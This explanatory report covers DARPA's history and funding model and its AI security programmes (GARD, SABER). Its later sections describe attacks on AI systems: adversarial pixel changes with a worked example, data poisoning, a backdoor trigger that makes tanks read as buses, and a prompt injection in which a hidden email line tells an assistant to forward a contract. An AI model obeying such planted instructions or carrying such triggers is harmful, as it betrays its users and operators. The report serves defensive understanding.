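# DARPA's funding of AI security research and its work with large technology companies

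## What is DARPA, and what does it mean by strategic surprise?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for high-risk research into new technology for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has also called the Department of War since 2025. It has no laboratories of its own and hires universities, companies and outside laboratories, which it calls performers, to find out whether an idea can work. It leaves most of the later development to the armed services and industry. Congress gave it $4.322 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, according to DARPA, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027. Its earlier projects contributed to the internet, stealth aircraft and the small GPS receivers in consumer devices. Some of its money now goes to securing AI systems and the software that essential services run on.

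### Sputnik and the founding of the agency

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. According to DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise*, it was common knowledge that both superpowers were working on satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a scientific collaboration that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. But many Americans had never imagined that the Soviet Union would launch one first. Lyndon Johnson, then Senate majority leader, later recalled his shock at the thought that another nation might overtake the United States in technology.

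There was also a military reason for alarm. Tony Tether, a former director of the agency, explains in the anniversary volume *DARPA* that a rocket able to carry an object round the Earth could also carry one halfway round it, and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. He adds that President Eisenhower found that each of the armed services had a space programme but none treated it as urgent. A Department of Defense directive of 7 February 1958 created the Advanced Research Projects Agency, five months before NASA existed. The agency added "Defense" to its name in 1972, as Van Atta notes in *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery*.

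DARPA's first mission was purely defensive, to prevent technological surprise. By 2009, the mission in its *Strategic Vision* also included creating such surprise for the country's adversaries. DARPA (2015) wrote of investments that "create or prevent strategic surprise", and DARPA still used the word "strategic" in 2024. The agency now describes its mission as "to create and prevent technological surprise for our national security". The offensive aim matters for software because a tool that finds flaws in American code will also find them in anyone else's.

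### What counts as a strategic surprise

For a research agency, a strategic surprise occurs when a rival suddenly gains a capability that a country did not expect and cannot quickly counter. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, defines it more broadly, without requiring a rival, as developments in technology that "significantly and unexpectedly invalidate core planning assumptions, alter a strategic domain" and so call for a major response. Under this definition, the people surprised must be those who set policy, so a development is no less a surprise if experts warned of it for years and nobody in charge listened.

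The first Soviet atomic bomb, for example, was a strategic surprise only because of its timing. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to build one eventually, but the Soviets tested it in August 1949, at least five years earlier than the analysts had estimated. The test helped push the United States towards the hydrogen bomb.

Other surprises have a different source. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study for the US Army, uses a list of four types that the Defense Intelligence Agency drew up:

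| Type of surprise | Example in the study |
|---|---|
| A major breakthrough in science or engineering | US stealth aircraft, which Soviet radar could not reliably detect |
| A secret advance that comes to light | Britain's machine for breaking the German Enigma cipher |
| Faster progress than anyone expected | British radar in 1940, ahead of Germany's |
| A new use of existing equipment | German massed tank divisions in France in 1940 |

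The committee judged that spending on science and technology is best suited to surprises that come from breakthroughs or unexpectedly fast progress. This limits what anyone should expect of DARPA, because a research budget does little against an enemy who keeps a secret well or finds a better way to use existing weapons such as tanks.

An intelligence failure about a known capability is different from strategic surprise in DARPA's sense. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, American analysts saw the Communist forces in Vietnam building up, but did not expect a major attack during the Tet holiday. The forces had no new weapon that research could have anticipated; the analysts misjudged how they would use the weapons they had. Richard Betts, whom *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* cites, uses a broader definition that includes Tet. He speaks of strategic surprise whenever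 the victim fails to see "whether, when, where, or how the adversary will strike", but he is writing about surprise attacks, while DARPA is concerned with technology.

In ordinary competition, by contrast, a rival's progress is expected. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that Langan Riekhof and Lin count as a strategic shock, because policymakers in Washington had assumed that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale. They no longer assumed this by June 2026, when another Chinese company, Z.ai, released its GLM-5.2 model. A US government centre assessed that model, much as a carmaker takes apart a competitor's new car.

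Sputnik is the founding case of strategic surprise, but it fits the definition imperfectly. The technology was no secret, and Van Atta remarks that in retrospect the satellite does not look like a particularly significant achievement. It mattered because of what it implied about missiles and because the American reaction was so large. Langan Riekhof and Lin accept that whether a surprise counts as strategic depends partly on the policymakers who respond to it. This makes it hard to say afterwards how many surprises an agency has prevented.

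### Two meanings of "AI security"

The phrase "AI security" covers two kinds of research, and DARPA funds both.

One kind of AI security research protects AI systems from attack. For example, an image classifier is a program trained to name what a photograph shows. An attacker can change the pixels in a picture of a panda by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier will label the animal a gibbon. The weakness is in what the program learned from its training data, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. The same method could make a system that identifies vehicles mistake a tank for a bus. *The 3 major security threats to AI* (Strout, 2019) reported that Jason Matheny, the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, put work on such attacks at less than one percent of AI spending in 2019.

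The other kind uses AI to protect ordinary software. In October 2026, AI found serious flaws, some decades old, in PHP, a programming language used by millions of websites. Governments and companies took their sites offline while they made repairs, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) to the director of national intelligence.

The two overlap. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by Congress's audit office, lists finding flaws in source code among the defensive uses of generative AI, and warns that the same tools give attackers new targets. A company that lets an AI system read and rewrite its code has to worry about someone deceiving that system.

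The second kind connects most directly with strategic surprise. An attacker needs one flaw and may need only hours to use it. Defenders have to test a repair and install it on every affected machine, which the senators wrote can take weeks or months across interconnected systems. A rival who could suddenly find flaws much faster than others repair them would have the sort of capability that DARPA's founders feared.

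### Flaws, repairs and the people who make them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. Suppose a program reserves memory for a 64-letter name, then copies in whatever the user types without checking the length. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory. This usually crashes the program, but an attacker who chooses the extra letters carefully may get the computer to run them as instructions. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw, in this case perhaps a single line that rejects names longer than 64 letters. It protects only the machines that have it installed.

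Fuzzing is a common way to look for such flaws. A fuzzer runs the program on a very large number of generated inputs (empty names, enormous names, names full of stray symbols) and records which ones cause a crash. Fuzzing takes little effort and does not require understanding the code. It tends to miss flaws that do not cause a crash and flaws triggered only by inputs that random changes are unlikely to produce.

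Programmers rarely write all their own code. For routine jobs such as compressing a file or encrypting a message, they use ready-made pieces called libraries. Many of these are open-source software, which anyone may read, use and propose changes to. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reports that an estimated 90% of modern applications contain open-source components. The maintainer, who looks after such a project and decides which changes to accept, is often a volunteer with a full-time job elsewhere. CMS OSPO's *CVE-2024-3094 Backdoor in XZ*, from the health agency that runs Medicare, calls the result the "Nebraska problem": much of the world's software depends on a project with too little money or too few people behind it.

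DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, told a hacker convention in 2025 that "ancient digital scaffolding" was holding everything up and that repairing it was beyond human scale, as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity*.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a package of open-source tools for compressing files. From 2009 it had one main maintainer, Lasse Collin. In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began to send in small improvements. In May and June 2022 other accounts, probably fake, pressed Collin on the project's mailing list to take on more help. By the end of that year Jia Tan had moved the project to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, owned its account there, and had published a release. Przymus and Durieux examined 1,020 recorded changes and 307 mailing-list messages. They found that most of the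 attacker's contributions were documentation and translations, and that only eight changes, all made in 2024, were malicious.

The attacker used those eight to install a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. They disguised the harmful code as test files, which normally contain unreadable data in a compression project. Part of the script that unpacked the code appeared only in the finished release packages, not in the public repository, where a reviewer would look. Collin (2024) confirmed in *XZ Utils backdoor* that Jia Tan had created and signed those packages.

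The real target was another program, OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not itself use XZ, but Debian and several other distributions (packaged versions of the Linux operating system) modify it to report to systemd, the program that starts and stops services. Systemd's library loads XZ's library. Once loaded, the malicious code replaced the function that checks a login key. Whoever held the attacker's private key could then log in with any password, or run commands without logging in.

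Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, caught the xz backdoor because logins on his test machine were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He published his findings in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* on 29 March 2024, when the bad code was mostly in pre-release versions of Linux. The next main releases of Debian and Red Hat were weeks away, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trusted Contributor Plants Sophisticated Backdoor in Critical Open-Source Library*. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

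*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils. One such component can reach institutions that have nothing else in common. For example, a hospital buys a patient records system that the supplier runs on Linux. The Linux distribution includes OpenSSH, which loads XZ through systemd, so the hospital depends on XZ even though nobody there chose it or is likely to have heard of it. A bank's payment server can depend on XZ in the same way, as can any weapon system with a computer that runs the same version of Linux. An attacker who compromises XZ does not have to break into each of them separately.

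It is less clear whether better tools for finding flaws would have stopped the attack. Most vulnerabilities are accidents, but this one was planted by someone who had patiently earned the right to publish releases. A program that analyzed only the public source code would have missed part of it. In *Lessons from XZ Utils*, written for the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, Cable and Black emphasize people instead. They argue that companies that profit from open-source software should contribute money or developers' time to its upkeep, so that security does not depend on one exhausted maintainer.

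### Other agencies with related work

Several federal bodies do work that outsiders easily mistake for DARPA's. Two of them were renamed after a September 2026 presidential order required agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order does not mark a technical milestone, as Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

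- The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, now the Super Intelligence Office, buys AI and puts it into use across the military.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, tests companies' AI models for risks to national security.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
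- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), for which Cable and Black wrote, helps civilian agencies and the operators of essential services to defend their systems.

The Pentagon office is the easiest to confuse with DARPA, especially since the department placed it under its under secretary for research and engineering in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Its job is still to get AI adopted. For example, it runs the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform built by Palantir. The testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department and works through voluntary agreements with developers, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its budget of $10 million a year, reported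 in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), is less than 0.25% of DARPA's.

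## How does DARPA choose and pay for research?

DARPA does most of its work through research programmes with a fixed end date. One program manager designs each programme, picks the teams and can stop their funding. Most program managers are scientists or engineers who come from a university, a company or a government laboratory and stay for about three to five years. Jack Ruina, who became director in 1961, began the tradition of giving program managers so much freedom, according to *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (Fuchs, 2010), a study of the agency's work on computer chips.

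A short term gives a program manager a reason to start quickly, and a new manager has no old projects to defend. But the person who knows most about a technology has often left before anyone is ready to use it.

### From an idea to a programme

Suppose a program manager wants a tool that repairs a common kind of memory flaw without human help. Usually, senior officers who work in DARPA's building put her in touch with military users, and she visits bases and laboratories to learn what people need and what researchers think is possible. If the idea still looks far-fetched, she can pay for a small preliminary study called a seedling, which DARPA describes as moving a concept from "disbelief" to "mere doubt".

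She then has to answer eight questions, the Heilmeier Catechism, which takes its name from George Heilmeier, director from 1975. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* presents them as a way of deciding how much risk a proposal is worth. Missouri S&T's *Learn More about Collaborating with DARPA*, a university's guide for its own researchers, has the full list. In paraphrase:

1. What is the goal, in words free of jargon?
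2. How do people do this now, and where do their methods fall short?
3. What is new about the idea, and why should it work?
4. Who would benefit, and how much would it matter to them?
5. What could go wrong?
6. What is the price?
7. How many months or years does it need?
8. Which tests, halfway and at the end, will show whether it has worked?

For the repair tool, she might answer the second question by saying that a skilled programmer fixes such flaws by hand and needs days for each. An outsider must be able to check the answer to the last question, so she might promise that the tool will repair 60 out of 100 planted flaws within 18 months without breaking anything else in the program.

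The list has changed over time. Fuchs gives six questions from Heilmeier's own directorship, all about the state of the technology, what was new and how to measure progress; none of them mentions cost or who would benefit. People who have used the questions also disagree about how strictly to take them. Steven Buchsbaum, a former program manager, calls them a "useful conversation starter" in The Learning Agency's *Does the Heilmeier Catechism Need a 2.0?*

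The program manager presents her answers to the head of her office and then to DARPA's director, who decides whether to fund the programme.

### Choosing the teams and testing their work

DARPA next publishes a call for proposals, usually as a broad agency announcement. The call describes the problem, and applicants propose their own methods. For the repair tool, one team might propose using mathematical proof, while another might propose a language model trained on thousands of old patches. Reviewers judge each proposal on its technical merit, its relevance to DARPA's mission and its cost.

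The technical offices also keep general calls open for ideas that fit no current programme. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026) lets researchers send short abstracts until June 2027, but they may submit a full proposal only if the office invites them. This spares them weeks of writing on ideas that have no chance. DARPA's *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026) lets applicants start with an executive summary. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for enabling technologies in artificial intelligence* describes another call for ideas in AI, secure software, information warfare, and offensive and defensive cybersecurity, with abstracts due by 1 November 2026.

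The program manager normally funds several performers at once and prefers teams with different methods. If three teams tackle the memory flaw in three ways, the programme can continue if one fails. A separate evaluation team, often from a non-profit laboratory such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, builds and runs the tests. It does not compete for the research money, so it gains nothing from a generous score. In the example, the evaluators would plant the 100 flaws and hide their locations from the performers.

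A programme usually has two or three phases, each ending in a go/no-go test. For example, a team that repairs 70 flaws goes on to harder flaws in larger pieces of software, while a team that repairs 20 may lose its funding.

These tests also have drawbacks. Tony Tether, director from 2001, tied money to results that teams had to deliver within a set time, typically six to nine months. Fuchs reports that the share of DARPA's funding that went to university researchers fell by nearly half under Tether, although the total stayed constant. Many of his calls for proposals also barred universities and small start-ups from leading a bid, so they had to join a large established company. Computer scientists complained loudly. Researchers who must show a result in nine months will choose problems that can yield one in that time, so short deadlines are poorly suited to finding radical ideas. But without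 firm tests, a program manager has little basis for deciding whether to give a likeable team another year.

DARPA's funding ends with the last phase. Someone else must then pay to turn the prototype into a reliable product, a step called transition. *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, 2001), a Potomac Institute study done under a DARPA contract, traced the routes that about 50 products took in the 1990s. Around 60% went straight to the part of an armed service that buys equipment, 30% went first to a company that spent its own money on them, and 10% went to a military laboratory for more research. The products that went through companies had the greatest impact on average, by the study's own ratings.

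Many technologies get stuck at this point. According to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), buyers want more mature technology than research agencies are willing to fund, a gap government auditors call the "valley of death". Richardson found that DARPA had few effective ways to keep promoting a product after its programme ended, particularly once the program manager had left, and recommended matching each manager's term to the length of the programme.

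### Four ways of paying

DARPA can pay for the same piece of research in several ways, and the choice affects who is willing to do it.

| Way of paying | Who bears the cost of failure | Who owns the results | Whom it attracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | Mostly the government, which usually repays research costs either way | The contractor usually keeps patents; the government can use the inventions free of charge | Defence contractors and research companies |
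| Grant | The government | The recipient usually keeps patents and publishes; the government can use the inventions free of charge | Universities and non-profit institutes |
| Other transaction agreement | Both sides, in shares they negotiate | Whatever the two sides negotiate | Commercial technology companies, start-ups and consortia |
| Prize | The entrant | Usually the entrant, subject to the contest's rules | Anyone who expects a fair chance of winning |

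A procurement contract suits a company that already works for the military, because it has the accounting systems that federal rules require and employs people who understand the rules. The same rules deter software firms with ordinary commercial customers. For example, a firm might have spent $10 million on a code-analysis tool before DARPA offers $1 million to extend it. Under a standard contract, the firm has to document which parts it built with its own money, or the government may gain broad rights to those parts too.

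An other transaction agreement avoids much of this, because most procurement rules do not apply to it. Congress first allowed DARPA to make such agreements in 1989. The two sides can specify exactly what the company keeps, and DARPA often pays fixed sums as the company reaches agreed milestones. For prototypes, the law generally requires either that a small business or a newcomer to defence work plays a significant part, or that the companies pay at least a third of the cost. Richardson judged that DARPA's flexible contracting had been a major benefit in its dealings with industry. Under these agreements, however, the government gets less of the detailed cost information it uses to check whether a price is fair.

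Grants carry the fewest conditions. A university that accepts one promises to do the research and report on it, and does not have to repay the money if the idea turns out to be wrong.

With a prize, DARPA announces a goal and pays whoever reaches it. It does not have to guess which team is best, and it owes nothing if everyone fails. Every team failed at its first Grand Challenge in 2004, a race for driverless vehicles across about 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle got as far as eight miles, and DARPA kept the $1 million prize. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and a Stanford team won $2 million.

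Teams that lose a contest pay for their own salaries, equipment and computing. In the 2024 semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge, for example, nearly 40 systems competed for seven prizes of $2 million each (DARPA, 2024). The average was about $350,000 per entry, but most entries won nothing. A team that cares only about the money should spend no more than the prize multiplied by its chance of winning. Many spend more because they also want publicity, customers or practice. DARPA therefore gets more research than it pays for, and students, companies and universities pay for the rest.

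This arrangement favours large companies, which can absorb a wasted year more easily than a start-up with six employees. DARPA has sometimes dealt with this by paying selected teams in advance, as it did before its 2007 race for driverless cars in city traffic, but money paid in advance does not reward success. DARPA can also attach conditions to the winnings. The semifinal winners had to agree to release their systems as open-source software to receive their prize money.

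### How much DARPA spends

The most recent figures come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the table of research spending that accompanies the president's budget request. All sums are in billions of dollars.

| | 2025, spent | 2026, enacted or planned | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's regular budget | 4.409 | 4.322 | 5.039 |
| Extra money from the July 2025 tax and spending law | – | 0.467 | – |
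| DARPA's part of Golden Dome, in a separate account | – | 0.698 | 0.174 |
| Total | 4.409 | 5.486 | 5.214 |

DARPA's regular budget would grow by about 17% in 2027, but this comparison leaves the extra money from the 2025 law out of the 2026 figure. With that money included, the growth would be about 5%. If DARPA's work on Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system, is also counted, the total would fall by about 5%.

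Just under 8% of the $5.039 billion would go to basic research, 42% to applied research, and 48% to advanced technology development, which includes building and demonstrating prototypes. The rest would pay for management. The total is about 1.5% of what the department wants to spend on research, development and testing in 2027.

DARPA's part of the department's table has no separate line for AI or cybersecurity. DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) still listed a project called Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis, which was part of a larger budget line for information and communications technology. DARPA spent $353 million on that line in 2025, or 8% of its budget. This is the nearest recent figure for the two fields, but a poor one, because the line also covered other computing research and left out AI work in areas such as command systems.

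Even that line disappeared in 2026, when DARPA regrouped its research under headings such as "Warfighting Performance". According to HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies*, a page on a commercial site that tracks government spending, some cyber research now shares a line with advanced electronics and command and control. The 2027 request for that line is $331 million. The regrouping makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether DARPA is spending more or less on AI security.

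Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in American AI companies at $109.1 billion in 2024, about 25 times DARPA's entire budget for the following year. The figure leaves out most of what the largest technology companies spend on their own data centres. DARPA cannot outspend these companies on general-purpose models, so its money can make a difference mainly on problems they have little commercial reason to solve.

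### What program managers contribute

DARPA is too small for its money alone to matter much to an industry this rich, but Fuchs argues that its program managers also change who works with whom. She studied four chip technologies that the agency's microelectronics office supported between 1992 and 2008. She interviewed 50 program managers, office directors, professors and company researchers, and checked their accounts against DARPA's archives and their publications and patents.

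One of the technologies was silicon-germanium, a material for faster chips. A university researcher brought a program manager a graph with two data points suggesting that adding germanium changed silicon's electrical properties as theory predicted. The program manager told him that "two dots don't make a program" and asked for a third. It arrived by fax the next day, and the program manager sent him a small amount of money. The program manager also called a researcher at IBM, learned that the company was looking at the same effect, and gave IBM about $2 million. At first, he may have been the only link between the people he was funding. Chipmakers later used the material in their main production lines.

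Program managers also brought people together in person. In the mid-1990s, one who wanted to discuss carbon nanotubes called a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, who arrived within two days. Fuchs found no shared publications or patents among the scientists at that meeting, so a study of published research would have missed the connection. She found that program managers used similar methods after Tether changed the rules in 2001, but more often to link start-ups and universities with established companies.

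Her interviews make it credible that a well-connected official can speed up a new field. They cannot show how often this happens, because she chose technologies that had already reached production or that experts considered important for the future. DARPA's effect is also uncertain in the silicon-germanium case, because IBM was already working on the idea and might well have pursued it without DARPA's $2 million.

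Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs and two colleagues, in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), ask where the approach should work at all. Their answer has three parts:

- The research should serve a definite mission.
- The technology should be at an early stage, when a modest effort may still bring large improvements.
- The ordinary system of companies, investors and grants should be failing to develop good ideas.

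They draw heavily on ARPA-E, an energy research agency that Congress modelled on DARPA. They consider it essential that program managers have real authority to design programmes, select projects and intervene in them, so an agency that copied the eight questions but made every decision by committee would lack the most important part of the model.

By this standard, DARPA has more reason to fund tools for securing open-source software than to fund general-purpose AI models. Open-source software is widely used and its maintainers often work unpaid, while investors already compete to fund the models.

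### How often results reach users

Richardson made one of the few attempts to measure DARPA's success rate. The study followed 18 programmes that began in 1991 and found that 12 (67%) had led to a transition. It compared this with research on commercial product development, which suggested that 18 to 25% of projects at a similar stage succeed.

The 67% success rate may overstate how often DARPA's usual work gets into use. Nine of the 18 programmes were either consortia, in which companies shared the cost, or projects whose main purpose was to get a technology into use. Seven of those nine succeeded, compared with five (56%) of the other nine, which were closer to DARPA's usual work. The study also counted a technology as a success once a major development project had adopted it, even if no soldier had yet used it. The sample is also small, and if three of the successful programmes had failed,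 the overall rate would have been 50%.

For DARPA's first forty years, the same study found records of 124 unclassified transitions, or about three a year. The study gives the rate as 1.6 a year, which does not match its total. The true number is probably higher, because when the researchers looked closely at the 1991 programmes, they found twice as many successes as they had listed earlier. They blamed the omissions on poor record-keeping, turnover of program managers, and companies that neglected to mention DARPA's support.

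The records were still a problem fourteen years later, when GAO, Congress's auditor, tried to measure transition among 150 programmes that DARPA had completed between 2010 and 2014. Its report, *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), concluded that DARPA had had some success but had defined transition too inconsistently for GAO to report a rate. One disputed project concerned ways to keep algae and barnacles off ships. Nextgov reported that DARPA counted it as a transition because it had gone on to further development, while GAO did not, because the project's funding had been cut off.

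The auditors then examined a random sample of ten programmes to see what helped, and identified four factors. Two were usually visible at the start: military or commercial demand for the technology, and a link to a field in which DARPA had a lasting interest. The other two, working closely with likely users and meeting clearly defined technical goals, emerged later. With only ten cases, these are plausible causes, and how much each one matters is unknown.

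GAO also found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority and gave program managers little training in it. GAO recommended more training, regular reviews of each program's transition plans and wider sharing of technical data. The Pentagon objected that the auditors had described some of DARPA's processes incorrectly and that the director already took part in such reviews. By 2018 DARPA planned no further action, and GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

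Higher figures from elsewhere in the Pentagon are no more reliable. In 2013 GAO reviewed defence programmes that exist solely to move technology into use. The programmes reported an average success rate of more than 70%, but about a quarter of the projects had gone to bodies such as test centres for further development, and most of the programmes did not track a technology after handing it over.

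### The trouble with famous successes

Because the audits provide so little evidence, people often judge DARPA by the internet and stealth aircraft. Suppose an agency runs 200 programmes and three of them lead to major breakthroughs. A history of those three would read the same whether the other 197 were useful or a waste. It also wouldn't show whether somebody else would have made the same breakthroughs a few years later.

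A simple success rate can mislead in the opposite direction. Richardson remarks that a single transition in a year would look like a poor result unless it was something like the internet. An agency could easily raise its rate by funding safer ideas. The study suggests this may have happened in 1991, because that year's technologies had less impact than the decade's average. If DARPA succeeded nine times out of ten, it would probably be neglecting the high-risk research it exists to fund.

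A fair test would include every programme from the day it started, use one definition of success, follow the results for at least ten years, and compare them with those of similar ideas that DARPA turned down. Richardson's study partly meets the first condition, because the researchers did not choose its 18 programmes for their success, but it did not compare them with rejected proposals.

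## What has DARPA funded to protect AI systems from attack?

DARPA has funded research on protecting AI systems from attack mainly through three public programmes. GARD, announced in 2019, looked for defences that would hold against many kinds of attack. AIQ, from 2024, looks for mathematical guarantees about what a model can do. SABER, from 2025, attacks the AI in military vehicles and drones to learn how easily an enemy could do the same. In March 2026 DARPA invited proposals for a fourth programme, Bordeaux, but almost everything about it is secret.

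### How people attack AI systems

Researchers have studied altered inputs more than any other attack. The panda that a classifier labels a gibbon is an example. The attacker looks for the small change that makes the model as wrong as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label, f is the model and δ is the change. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. The limit ε keeps the change to each pixel too small for a person to notice.

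Suppose a simple classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels (0 for black, 1 for white) by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. A positive score means "tank" and a negative one means "bus". One picture of a tank scores 1.5, which the logistic formula converts to an 82% probability of a tank. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.02 darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one, each by the full 0.02. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0002, but all 10,000 together lower it by 2, to −0.5. The classifier now answers "bus", because the probability of a tank has fallen to 38%, and the loss (minus the logarithm of that probability) has risen from 0.20 to 0.97. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02.

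An attacker who has a model's weights, known as white-box access, can calculate which way to change each pixel to fool the model. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers, so they have to find the right changes by trial and error or practise on a similar model.

Other attackers use data poisoning, which means tampering with the examples a model learns from. DARPA's call for proposals for its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* programme (2025) describes an attacker who breaks into a store of training data and alters it. The model then fails in one environment but still performs well on test ranges.

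A hidden trigger, also called a trojan or backdoor, is a more selective form of poisoning. The attacker might add a few hundred pictures of tanks with a small yellow square in the corner, all labelled "bus". The model learns that the square means "bus", and ordinary tests miss this because none of the test pictures contains the square. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research body, has funded work on detecting such triggers through its TrojAI programme.

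Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. For example, an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarize the day's emails. One email contains a line in white text on a white background that tells the assistant to forward the latest contract to an outside address. The model receives the worker's request and the emails as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to tell which parts are instructions it should follow. The more the assistant is allowed to do, the more harm an attack can cause.

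Attackers can also steal information from a finished model by working backwards to the data used to train it, according to Matheny, who also warned about AI spending. He advised protecting a model trained on classified data as strictly as the most secret item in that data.

### GARD and the defences that failed

By 2019 researchers had proposed many defences against altered inputs, and other researchers had broken most of them within months. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them relied on the same accidental effect, which was to disrupt the attacker's calculation of which way to push each pixel. Rounding off the pixel values, for example, can do this. The standard attack then fails and the defence looks strong, but an attacker can make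 the calculation work again by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation. The three researchers broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

DARPA announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) in February 2019. The programme aimed to develop a theory of what makes a model hard to fool, build defences that worked against whole classes of attack, and test those defences in realistic scenarios. Intel and Georgia Tech led one team, which tried to use consistency over space and time as a defence. If a model identifies an object in a video as a bus in one frame, a bird in the next and a bus again in the third, something is probably wrong with the second frame.

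Two Six Technologies (a defence research company), IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research built the shared tools, which DARPA publicized in 2021. Armory is a testbed that runs a chosen attack against a chosen defence under fixed conditions so that others can repeat the result. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM began before GARD, is a library of ready-made attacks and defences. MITRE's APRICOT is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs, taken in public places, of printed patches designed to confuse object detectors. Google's researchers contributed a set of deliberately flawed defences so that newcomers could practise finding the flaws.

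In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues tested thirteen more published defences and got past all of them. Most of the inventors had already designed attacks against their own defence, but had not tried hard enough. The lesson for GARD was that a defence's score on a standard set of attacks is a poor measure of its strength. An evaluator has to study how the defence works and write an attack for it. A testbed can support this slow, skilled work but cannot replace it.

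Adversarial training held up better than most approaches. Developers attack the model throughout its training and teach it the correct answers to the altered pictures. This makes attacks harder, but it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures, and it protects best against the kind of change the developers anticipated.

IBM gave the toolbox to a Linux Foundation body in 2020, and it remains open source now that GARD has ended. DARPA passed GARD's work to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, for which IBM built a version of the toolbox called HEART. This counts as a transition of testing tools, but GARD did not produce the guarantee of robustness in its name. DARPA's 2025 call for SABER still describes AI models as brittle.

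### SABER: attacking military AI in the field

Most of the published attacks worked for researchers who had the model's weights and could control every pixel of its input, but an enemy would usually have neither. According to DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, nobody had demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks to military systems "remain largely unknown". Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages the programme, said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that the main gap was understanding how an adversary could combine different attacks "to cause real harm on the battlefield".

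SABER assembles a red team, a group that plays the enemy, from government specialists and the companies it hires. The team attacks two kinds of machine that the armed forces could be using within one to three years. In the first exercise, it tries to slow a driverless ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make small helicopter-type drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or a strike. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of one week each.

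The red team starts without passwords, model weights or a backdoor installed for it. It may use printed objects, radio or light emissions, hacking, or a combination of these. For example, it might place a non-reflective patch where the vehicle's camera will see it, or break into the computer where engineers retrain the model. An attack counts only if it defeats the AI, so hacking into a vehicle to change its model's weights counts, but hacking directly into the steering does not.

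DARPA scores the red team with a formula:

ARTE = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the machine's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, both scaled between zero and one, and the θs are weights that reflect what matters in the scenario. The team should beat its own first result by 10%, then 20%, then 40%.

Suppose the three weights are equal, the first attack cuts the vehicle's speed to 90% of normal, and T and C are both 0.6. The score is then 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and the 40% target is a score of 2. The team could reach it by cutting the vehicle's speed to 50% of normal and reducing time and cost slightly, to 0.5 each. It could also leave the speed at 90% and halve the time and cost. Cheaper, quicker attacks score higher, which makes sense if an enemy would want them too, but a rising score does not necessarily mean the team is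 doing more damage.

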